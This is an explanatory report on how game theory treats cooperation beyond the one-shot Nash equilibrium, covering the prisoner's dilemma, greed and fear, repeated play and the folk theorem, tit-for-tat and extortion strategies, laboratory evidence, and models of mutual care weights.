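# Cooperation beyond Nash equilibrium: what game theory says about mutual care and linked interests

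## The claim to be judged and the game behind it

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its oldest problems concerns two parties who would both gain by working together, although each could gain more by cheating. People often answer that the two will keep cooperating because they care for each other or need each other. They say this of spouses, business partners and allied states, and some now say it of humans and AI systems. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a "conditional mutualism" between humans and AI.

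Some research supports the claim. According to *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, people who believe that their fortunes rise and fall together value the relationship more and are more likely to help each other in times of need. The paper also describes theories on which people fight when one side's success harms the other, so the kind of tie between two parties matters. The strength of the tie and how much each party could gain by cheating matter too. Comparing these two quantities requires a model that puts numbers on them, usually the prisoner's dilemma.

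### One play of the prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research organisation, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners, in which two suspects sit in separate cells and each may confess or stay silent. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get heavier sentences if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

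The general form has two players, A and B, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Four letters stand for the payoffs: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In the running example T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with A's payoff first in each cell:

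| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers are material payoffs, such as money or goods. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explicitly leaves open what else the players value. If the numbers already covered everything A and B wanted, including each other's happiness, adding care would count it twice. Players need not be selfish to face this dilemma. Two charities with different causes could face the same table, each wanting the money only for the people it serves.

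If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A player's *best response* is the strategy with the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player, so defection is A's best response in both cases. A *dominant strategy* does better than every alternative, whatever the other player does. Defection is dominant for A and, because the table is symmetric, for B as well. A can work this out from A's own payoffs, without guessing what B is like.

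A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the definition and proved that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random between their options. In the running example, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who switches from it alone drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 by switching to defection, and where only one player cooperates, that player gains 1 by switching.

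Defecting is still A's best reply if B randomises. If B cooperates with probability q, A expects 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single play.

Mutual defection is also a poor outcome, because moving to mutual cooperation lifts both players from 1 to 3. A change like this, which leaves someone better off and nobody worse off, is called a *Pareto improvement*. None of the other three outcomes allows one. Players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 per round, less than the 3 they get from mutual cooperation. Many researchers make this a condition of the game, written as 2R > T + S.

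Nash's theory assumes that the players act independently, with no communication and no one to enforce an agreement. Talk by itself would change little here, because a player who defects would still get 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

### Greed and fear

A player has two separate incentives to defect. *Greed* is T − R, what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. *Fear* is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001) used these terms in *Cooperation in PD Games*, their study of what predicts cooperation; Gächter and colleagues prefer "temptation" and "risk". Greed and fear here are differences between payoffs, not states of mind, as Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) stress in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*.

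The gain from defecting is an average of the two, weighted by the chance q that the other player cooperates:

gain from defecting = q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)

In a simple swap, the two pressures are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. If Rose hands hers over, Bill can have both caps by keeping his. If she keeps hers, he avoids being left with none by keeping his. Either way, keeping his cap makes him better off by the value of that cap.

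Most dealings are less even. In the running example greed is 2 and fear is 1. The second example reverses them, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here greed is 1 and fear is 2. Defection is still dominant and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, but trust has the opposite effect on the incentive to defect. In the running example, A gains 1 + q by defecting, so the gain grows as A becomes surer that B will cooperate. In this second example, A gains 2 − q, so the same confidence shrinks the gain but never eliminates it.

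The games also differ in what one cooperator can achieve alone. If both players are defecting in the running example and one switches to cooperation, that player loses 1 and the other gains 4. In the second example, the player who switches loses 2 and the other gains 2, so the pair gains nothing until both cooperate.

When two players want only their own material payoff and meet once, only the order of the payoffs affects their choice. Their sizes matter too when the players care about each other or expect to meet again. A single measure of how hard a game is can hide the difference between greed and fear. The best-known measure, the psychologist Anatol Rapoport's K-index, divides the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, by the range of payoffs, T − S. It is 0.4 in the running example and 0.25 in the second, but exchanging greed for fear within either game would not change it.

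A prisoner's dilemma needs both pressures, greed and fear. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) explains that greed alone gives the game known as Chicken, and fear alone gives the Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, a player who is sure the other will cooperate wants to cooperate too, so reassurance can be enough to produce cooperation, which it is not in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Care, linked interests and commitment

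*Care* means that a player counts the other's payoff as part of what they want. For example, a woman might drive her brother to the airport at five in the morning because she wants him to catch his flight. *Linked interests* exist when one party's material payoff depends on the other's, whatever either feels. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* gives the example of two people who can earn their living only by working together. *Commitment* is a step that a party takes beforehand to prevent or penalize its own later cheating. For example, a builder might agree to forfeit a deposit if the work stops halfway.

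Care and linked interests can exist entirely without each other, though everyday talk treats them as one thing because people who depend on each other often grow fond of each other. *Cooperating to show that you care* describes how one party can have a stake in another that doesn't know the first exists. For example, a café beside a theatre benefits when the theatre fills its seats, but the theatre's manager may never have heard of the café. Saying "they need each other" would obscure the fact that this link runs only one way.

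Evidence of mutual care is weak evidence of linked interests, and vice versa. Giving something up without getting anything back is a sign of care. To find out whether two firms have linked interests, one would look at their accounts.

### What "beyond Nash equilibrium" can mean

Writers who say that cooperation goes beyond Nash equilibrium may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean an equilibrium that exists when the game is repeated but not when it is played once. When two players expect to meet again, a strategy is a plan for the whole relationship, and it can make later choices depend on what the other player did earlier. Nash recognised this in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He distinguished games with a known last round from games without one, and for the second kind he described a plan now called "grim",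 which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. Two players who both follow grim can be in equilibrium if they give future payoffs enough weight.

Others mean a Nash equilibrium of the game that results once care or shared stakes have changed the payoffs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) models care by adding α times the other player's payoff to a player's own, where α, the care weight, is zero for someone indifferent to the other. With α = 0.5 in the running example, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 to each player, and defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 + 0 = 5. Every cell needs the same adjustment. The adjusted table may have different equilibria, and how large α must be for that depends on the payoffs. Linked interests change the material payoffs directly, for instance when two firms own shares in each other.

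Nash's test still applies when a game is repeated or its payoffs are changed. The players end up better off than under mutual defection, but still at a point where neither gains by changing strategy alone in the new game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers several such changes with one theorem: repeated play, reputations that follow a player from partner to partner, mediators to whom players can hand over their choice, and contracts that attach payments to actions. Under each arrangement, an outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single game can itself arise in an equilibrium where the players would want to carry out their threats when the time came. A claim that such an arrangement sustains cooperation therefore holds only if neither player could do better by cheating, given everything that would follow.

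The remaining possibility is to change what counts as a solution. One alternative is Berge equilibrium, in which each player's opponents do the best they can for that player, given what the player is doing. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) describes this as altruism in the way people play, with their preferences unchanged. In the running example, if A cooperates, B can give A either 3 or 0, so B cooperates, and A does the same for B. Mutual defection is not a Berge equilibrium because B could raise A's payoff from 1 to 5 by cooperating.

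Savva and colleagues also discuss the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, in which a player considering a change assumes everyone else would change in the same way. The player then chooses between 3 for both and 1 for both.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It considers two identical copies of an AI agent playing each other. Each copy can treat its own decision as evidence of what the other will decide, so it can expect a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. The paper's "embedded equilibria" build this evidence into the definition of a rational choice. The orthodox reply is that A's choice does not cause B's, and that A still earns more by defecting when B's choice is held fixed.

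That reply applies to all of these standards. At mutual cooperation, a player who defected alone would still collect 5 instead of 3, so anyone who relies on such a standard needs evidence that the parties reason that way. Their cooperation may not be enough evidence, since Savva and colleagues note that Berge and Kantian players behave alike in social dilemmas.

The distinction between changed payoffs and changed standards is also less sharp than it seems. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) points out that a Berge equilibrium of a two-player game corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of the same game with the players' payoffs exchanged.

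Popular accounts seldom make clear which meaning they use. In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), the physicist Alexandre Morozov says that he and a colleague "broke the shackles" of the prisoner's dilemma with a model in which individuals cooperate with some partners and cheat others. The payoffs he gives are 10 each for mutual cooperation, 20 and −10 when one side cheats, and zero when both do. In any single meeting, a player still scores 10 more by cheating, whatever the partner does. His result is about which habits spread through a population over many generations, and it gives two particular parties no new reason to trust each other.

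### The questions to ask

Someone who has to judge whether a tie will keep two parties cooperating can work through these questions in order:

1. Would the two cooperate without any care, simply because they expect to meet again? How likely is another round, and how much does each value it?
2. How much does each care about the other, and would that be enough to change a choice they made only once?
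3. If they care and also meet repeatedly, does the care make cheating less likely, or does it make each reluctant to punish a cheat?
4. How far does each party's material payoff really depend on the other's, and what would each get by walking away?
5. Can either make a promise or a threat that it would still want to carry out when the time came?
6. If caring costs something, would caring parties last in competition with parties that do not care?
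7. Do people and AI systems play these games as the models predict?
8. When the two parties are humans and AI systems, does the proposed tie rest on attachment, on need or on enforceable rules?
9. What would become of the cooperation if one side came to need the other less?

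## What repeated play sustains without any care

Two players who care nothing for each other may still cooperate if they expect to meet again, because a player who cheats today can lose the partner's cooperation tomorrow. Whether that loss outweighs the gain from cheating depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one, including the chance that there is a next round. If a trader values next month's income at 95 per cent of this month's and sees an 80 per cent chance that the business relationship will last that long, her δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

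### How patient the players must be

Suppose B follows grim, cooperating until A defects and then defecting for ever. If A always cooperates, A gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If A defects now, A gets T once. B defects from the next round on, A's best response is to defect too, and A gets P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

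δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the running example, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 1/2, cooperating and cheating are both worth 6. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating only 14. Waiting a few rounds before cheating doesn't help, because A faces the same comparison in every round.

B's threat is credible because once A has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and neither gains by cooperating alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if the players would want to follow it from every point the game could reach, including points that follow a defection.

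The second example gives the same threshold, (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2, even though being exploited is worse there. S does not appear in the formula because the calculation assumes that the partner will start by cooperating. Real players cannot assume this, and their doubts matter a great deal.

The threshold of one half applies only to cooperating in every round. Less patient players in the running example could take turns exploiting each other. The player being exploited gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, which is at least as good as permanent defection if δ is 1/4 or more. In the second example, turn-taking averages 2 per round, no more than mutual defection, so it can't replace cooperation at any δ below 1.

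### What the folk theorem promises

The general result is known as the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) credits one version to the economist James Friedman, who published it in 1971. In this version, if the players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game can sustain any pattern of play that gives every player a higher average payoff than some Nash equilibrium of the single game. The threat of a permanent return to that equilibrium deters players from deviating.

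Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to any feasible payoffs above each player's *minimax* level, which is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Their result needs no further condition with two players. With three or more, the feasible payoffs must generally make it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma the two versions cover the same outcomes, because a player can always secure P by defecting and P is also the single-game equilibrium payoff. Both versions assume that the game has no known last round and that players can see each other's past moves.

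The theorem covers many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In the running example, B might always cooperate while A defects every other round. A would then average 4 per round and B 1.5, which B could still prefer to the 1 per round that would follow a breakdown. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, since nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who always defects. A δ above 1/2 therefore shows that lasting cooperation is possible in the running example, but not how likely it is between two particular players.

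### What breaks the result

Suppose both players know that round 10 is the last. Both defect in it, as they would in a single play, because no later round follows. Nothing they do in round 9 can then change round 10, so they defect in round 9 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is *backward induction*, and it rules out cooperation in a game of any length, provided that both players know when the game ends and trust each other to reason this way. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss a way out that other economists had proposed. If A thinks there is a small chance that B is someone who cooperates until cheated, A has a reason to keep B's goodwill, and B has a reason to act like such a person. But the prediction then depends on what kind of irrationality A suspects. By varying it, Fudenberg and Maskin could produce any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

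Poor monitoring raises the patience required. If B notices cheating only after k rounds, A collects T in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the running example, A's δ must then be at least 0.71 if detection takes two rounds, 0.87 if it takes five, and 0.93 if it takes ten.

Weak punishment has a similar effect. P in the formula is what the cheat gets once the partner responds. If B could hold A only to 2 per round instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If A still got 3 or more after cheating, no amount of patience would sustain cooperation. B may be unable to punish A because B depends more on the dealings. This is a question of outside options, which the report covers later with linked interests.

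Mistakes can end cooperation even when both players intend to cooperate. If two grim players each slip in one round out of fifty, the first slip will come after about 25 rounds on average, and they will defect forever afterwards.

### Forgiveness and its limits

Tit-for-tat is less severe than grim. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the strategy famous with two computer tournaments, in which entrants submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the running example. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes both. Tit-for-tat won the first, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63 and in which Axelrod kept the length of the games secret. He credited its success to five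 properties: a tit-for-tat player never defects first, retaliates, forgives, doesn't try to outscore the partner and is easy to understand.

Knight and colleagues ran the surviving code of the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which resembles tit-for-tat but can break out of mutual retaliation, won most of the rest. The original field also suited tit-for-tat unusually well, and several lesser-known entries did well once the researchers added noise or a more varied set of opponents. So the tournaments are good evidence for starting cooperatively and retaliating against defection, but weaker evidence for tit-for-tat in particular.

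Noise is a problem for tit-for-tat because one mistake starts a cycle of retaliation. If A defects by mistake, B defects in the next round while A goes back to cooperating, then A copies B's defection, and they keep alternating. Until another mistake interrupts the cycle, each player averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. Patient players would rather let the first mistake pass than start this cycle, so the threat to retaliate isn't fully credible either.

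*Generous tit-for-tat* repairs this by forgiving some defections at random, but only up to a limit. Suppose B forgives a share q of defections. In the running example, a very patient A who cheats once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 in the first round and 3q on average in the next, while cooperating in both rounds would give 6. A therefore gains by cheating if q is above 1/3.

In *win-stay-lose-shift*, a player repeats the last choice after getting T or R and changes it after getting P or S. If A defects by mistake, A gets T and defects again, while B gets S and switches to defection. Both then get P and switch back to cooperation, so the pair recovers within two rounds. But this punishment is too short to deter cheating in the running example. A partner who defects in every round alternates between 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, and any discounting makes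 defection better.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) compared strategies in simulated populations whose members copy the more successful players. Generous strategies, which reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly, lasted best in all but the smallest populations. Other strategies could displace both tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift.

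### Extortion

Repeated play can also reward someone who cooperates just often enough to keep the partner interested. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how to do this systematically. Press and Dyson, in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe a family of strategies that fix a straight-line relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. An extortioner uses one to claim a multiple χ of the partner's gain over mutual defection:

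A's average − P = χ × (B's average − P)

With χ = 3 in the running example, A can cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting B, and never after mutual defection. B can then raise its own average payoff only by raising A's three times as much. B does best by cooperating in every round, which gives A about 3.73 and B about 1.91. With a χ = 1 strategy, such as tit-for-tat, the two gain equally.

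Extortion works on a partner who just adjusts towards higher payoffs. It can fail if B understands what A is doing, since B can refuse to cooperate until A offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing is useless if A has fixed the strategy and stopped paying attention. Extortion also fails against itself, because two extortioners hold each other to 1 per round. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) therefore finds that extortion cannot be the end point of evolution within one population, though it does much better when the players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it.

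People often refuse to cooperate with an extortionate opponent. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what their opponent was. The payoffs, in euros, were one tenth of those in the running example. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, but they made only 19 to 21 cents per round, while generous programs made about 24. The students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortionate programs and 68 per cent against generous ones. Refusing to cooperate cost the students money, and it cost a strongly extortionate program more than twice as much.

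That result depends on the setting. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played for longer and knew they faced a computer. Extortion then earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the mutual cooperation payoff. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people playing each other do try to extort, but succeed only where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. Elsewhere, their attempts made cooperation collapse. Steady cooperation by one side therefore doesn't prove that the terms are fair.

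### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters create an indefinite future by deciding at random after each round whether the game continues, so the chance of another round serves as δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 such studies and one-shot comparisons, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. Participants played a series of repeated games, each with a new partner.

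People respond more strongly to the chance of another round as they gain experience. For one typical set of payoffs, the survey's estimates imply that raising this chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation in the opening round by 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth.

By the seventh game, 49 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round where an equilibrium could sustain cooperation, compared with 14 per cent where none could. Cooperation was more common where it could be sustained, as the theory predicts, but about half of the participants still defected there. Rates also varied widely among the treatments that met the equilibrium condition. In one, 86 per cent cooperated, while in another, where players lost very heavily if they cooperated and their partner defected, hardly anyone did.

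Doubt about the partner explains much of this. Suppose A thinks that B is equally likely to follow grim or to defect always. A can then follow grim too or defect always, and adding up the payoffs shows that grim is the better choice if

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

The numerator is greed plus fear, so S now matters. The threshold is 0.6 in the running example and 0.75 in the second example, and it equals 1 minus Rapoport's K-index. Economists call cooperation *risk dominant* when it passes this test. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that, in the fifteenth game, players cooperated in the opening round 63 per cent of the time where cooperation was risk dominant and 20 per cent of the time where it was not.

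For both examples, the table shows how sure A must be that B will follow grim before cooperation becomes worthwhile. It also shows the opening cooperation predicted by the equation that Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted to choices in fifteenth games. These predictions are rough because the equation smooths over the thresholds.

| δ | Running example: confidence needed | Running example: predicted cooperation | Second example: confidence needed | Second example: predicted cooperation |
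|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 43% | 100% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 51% | 80% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 64% | 50% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 75% | 20% | 56% |

Both games have the same grim-trigger threshold, but cooperating in the second takes more trust at every δ above it. Even when a game passes the stricter test, most people may not cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only where the payoffs and the chance of another round were enough to pass that test by a wide margin.

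The experiments also confirm most of the weak points that theory predicts. When players know which round is last, cooperation in that round drops close to zero. In a study that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, cooperation fell to about the level of single games when people in groups of 6 or 14 changed anonymous partners every round, while fixed pairs kept cooperating. In theory, the groups could have kept cooperating too, because one defection could spread distrust until it reached the original defector.

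Imperfect information reduced cooperation less than one might expect. In one experiment, each player got a private report of the other's choice. When the reports were right 90 per cent of the time, 78 per cent of players opened by cooperating. At 60 per cent accuracy, 44 per cent did, which is about what the survey's estimates predict for a single play. People adapt to noise by waiting for two or three bad signals before punishing, or by cooperating again afterwards. With good information, most people use one of three simple strategies: always defect, grim or tit-for-tat. Win-stay-lose-shift is rare.

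Little of this cooperation seems to come from care. In games where an equilibrium could sustain cooperation, people who gave away more money in a separate test of generosity were no more likely to cooperate. When asked for their reasons, most players said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run.

### Judging the partner's motives

All the strategies so far respond to what the partner did. People also ask why. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated agent that does something similar, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It maximises

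own payoff + b × partner's payoff

where b is the probability it assigns to the partner following this same rule. It starts at b = 0.5 and updates after every action. The agent does put weight on another's payoff, so it isn't purely self-interested, but that weight shrinks towards zero when the partner looks selfish.

In a game where a player can pay 1 to give the other 3, if Alice keeps her money in the first round, Bob infers that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it just after Bob kept his, she may be selfish or responding to Bob's refusal, so Bob lowers his opinion of her less. A tit-for-tat player would respond to both refusals in the same way.

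In simulated populations where payoffs changed with every interaction, these agents became the most common type when pairs met at least three times. Over nine rounds, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30 per cent of actions were mistakes. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, they beat tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and extortion under most conditions tested. They also sustained cooperation in shorter and noisier games.

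Misperceiving others' actions hurt the agents much more than making mistakes in their own. In populations whose members met only once and judged each other by watching, selfish players took over when about 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong. The agents also had an advantage that people lack, because they judged each other's motives from a short list that matched the types actually present. A partner with a motive not on the list would be a harder test.

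### Who can observe, who can punish, how long will it last?

These questions decide what repetition can do for two parties who don't care about each other. They apply beyond pairs: Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, likewise ties the scope for cooperation to the structure of interactions, the information people have and the punishments open to them. For two parties, the answers fit into one condition:

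δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P′)

Here k is the number of rounds before the partner responds to cheating, and P′ is what the cheat gets per round after that.

In one example, two firms deal with each other monthly at the running example's payoffs, each with a δ of 0.95. If each sees the other's conduct at once, 0.95 is far above the required 1/2. If only a yearly audit reveals cheating, the left side falls to 0.95¹², or 0.54, and cooperation is barely sustainable. If the cheated firm also can't hold the other below 2 per month, the requirement rises to 2/3 and cooperation fails. Each firm must meet the requirement with its own numbers, so the firm to check first is the one that expects to leave sooner, can hide more or has less to fear from retaliation.

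## How much care changes a single choice

Two parties who will never meet again can't punish each other later, so whether they cooperate depends on what they want from this one meeting. Suppose A's care weight for B is α. How large must α be before A cooperates?

### What helping costs and what it gives

Suppose B cooperates. In the running example, A then gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so A gives up 2 by cooperating, and B gets 3 instead of 0. Cooperating is worthwhile for A if α is at least 2/3. If B defects, A gives up only 1 by cooperating and raises B's payoff from 1 to 5, so an α of 1/4 is enough.

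In general, A cooperates

- with a cooperator if α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)
- with a defector if α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P)

The numerators are greed and fear, and the denominators are what the partner gains from A's cooperation.

The weight in these conditions is A's own. Defection is dominant for a wholly selfish player, however much the partner cares. One of Hashidate's propositions ties a player's choice to the partner's weight instead, which wrongly implies that a wholly selfish player would cooperate with a sufficiently caring partner.

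With α below 1/4 in the running example, defection is still dominant. With α above 2/3, cooperation is dominant. Between the two, something less obvious happens. This is the table when both players have an α of 0.5:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Each player now wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects, as in Chicken. In the two equilibria without randomising, one player defects and the other cooperates, with material payoffs of 5 and 0. The cooperator would get a higher material payoff by defecting too, but cares enough about the partner's gain to accept the loss. In a third equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 2/3 and gets an average material payoff of about 2.6. With moderate care on both sides, neither mutual defection nor mutual cooperation is an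 equilibrium.

One-sided care is enough to produce exploitation. If A's weight is above 1/4 and B is selfish, the only equilibrium has A cooperating and B defecting. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, finds the same when an altruist meets an egoist. Caring more does not help A. If A's weight is 0.9 and B's is 0.6, B still defects and takes the 5. Mutual cooperation requires both weights to reach 2/3, so it depends on whichever player cares less.

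In the second example, the thresholds are 1/3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. With α = 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 4.5 to each player and defecting on a cooperator is worth 4, so neither gains by defecting. But mutual defection is worth 3 and cooperating with a defector only 2, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium and the game has become a Stag Hunt. A moderately caring player is safer here, because only someone with a weight of 1 or more would cooperate with a known defector. But two people with weights of 0.9 may both defect if each expects the other to.

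When greed equals fear, as with Bill and Rose's caps, the two thresholds are the same. If helping costs c and gives the other player b, each player needs an α of c/b, whatever the other does. Whether two parties care enough therefore depends on the choice they face. An α of 0.1 is enough for a favour that costs 1 and gives 20, where the threshold is 0.05, but not for one that costs 1 and gives 2, where the threshold is 0.5.

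### What each expects of the other

A often has to choose without knowing what B will do. If B cooperates with probability q, A can average the costs and benefits of cooperating over the two possibilities. A then cooperates if

α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)]

This is (1 + q)/(4 − q) in the running example and (2 − q)/(2 + q) in the second example:

| Chance that B cooperates | Care needed, running example | Care needed, second example |
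|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In the running example, the more A trusts its partner, the more A has to care about that partner to cooperate, because a trusted partner is more tempting to exploit. In the second example, A needs less care when it trusts its partner more.

An experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues, which Hashidate cites, fits the formula reasonably well. The experimenters kept T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1, and raised R from 3 to 6 in steps of 1. This lowered the care needed to cooperate with a cooperator from 2 to 1/5, and cooperation rose from 23 per cent to 34, 51 and then 60 per cent. When R is 6, the care needed is 1/5 whatever the partner does, so a player's expectations about the partner don't affect the threshold. If care were the only motive, the 40 per cent who still defected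 would all have had care weights below 1/5.

Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Hashidate considers players who know their own care weight but not their partner's. His main example subtracts 2 from each payoff in the second example, which leaves the thresholds unchanged, and spreads the weights evenly between 1/3 and 1. With these same players and payoffs, there are two equilibria. In one, everyone expects defection, and practically everyone defects because cooperating takes a weight of 1. In the other, everyone expects cooperation, and everyone cooperates because a weight of 1/3 is enough.

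They are not equally stable, though. If people expected just 10 per cent of others to cooperate, about 14 per cent would want to. If they then expected 14 per cent, 20 per cent would want to, and so on until everyone cooperated. But this depends on nobody having a weight below 1/3. If the weights were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, only two thirds of people would cooperate even if they expected everyone else to. Once people expected two thirds, only half would cooperate, then two fifths, then a third, and cooperation would eventually disappear. Universal defection is the only equilibrium in this population, although the average weight is 1/2, well above the 1/3 needed to cooperate with a trusted partner.

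Hashidate concludes that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other. In the second example, that is true only of people with weights between 1/3 and 1. Whatever they believed about others, people with weights below 1/3 would not cooperate and people with weights above 1 would. Those below 1/3 can also undermine the trust that others need in order to cooperate.

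The running example has no such pair of equilibria, because people are less willing to cooperate when they expect more cooperation from others. If weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, there is only one equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule. In it, people with weights above 0.44 cooperate, which is about 54 per cent of everyone.

Hashidate then lets players doubt their own estimates. The less confident players are, the more pessimistic the estimate they act on, and he argues that enough doubt can destroy cooperation that the original estimate would have supported. In the second example, a player with α = 0.5 needs to think that the partner will cooperate with probability at least 2/3. An estimate of 0.75 is high enough, but if the player doubts it and acts as if it were 0.6, the player defects.

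In the running example, the same caution has the opposite effect. A player with α = 0.5 cooperates only if the partner's chance of cooperating is at most 2/3, so lowering their estimate of that chance from 0.75 to 0.6 makes them switch from defecting to cooperating. Hashidate states his result for games in which greed is at least as large as fear, but his cutoff formula implies that pessimism lowers the care needed in those games. His conclusion follows from the formula only when fear is larger than greed.

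### Caring about the other's happiness

So far A has cared about B's material payoff. People who love each other usually want each other to be happy, and if B loves A too, part of B's happiness comes from A's. Each person's happiness, H, then depends on the other's:

H(A) = A's payoff + a × H(B)
H(B) = B's payoff + b × H(A)

Here a and b are the weights that A and B place on each other's happiness. Putting the second equation into the first gives

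H(A) = (A's payoff + a × B's payoff)/(1 − ab)

If ab is below 1, dividing by 1 − ab increases the value of every outcome by the same factor, so the feedback makes both people happier without changing their choices or the thresholds. With both weights at 0.5 in the running example, the value to A of mutual cooperation rises from 4.5 to 6 and the value of defecting on a cooperator rises from 5 to about 6.7, so A still prefers to defect.

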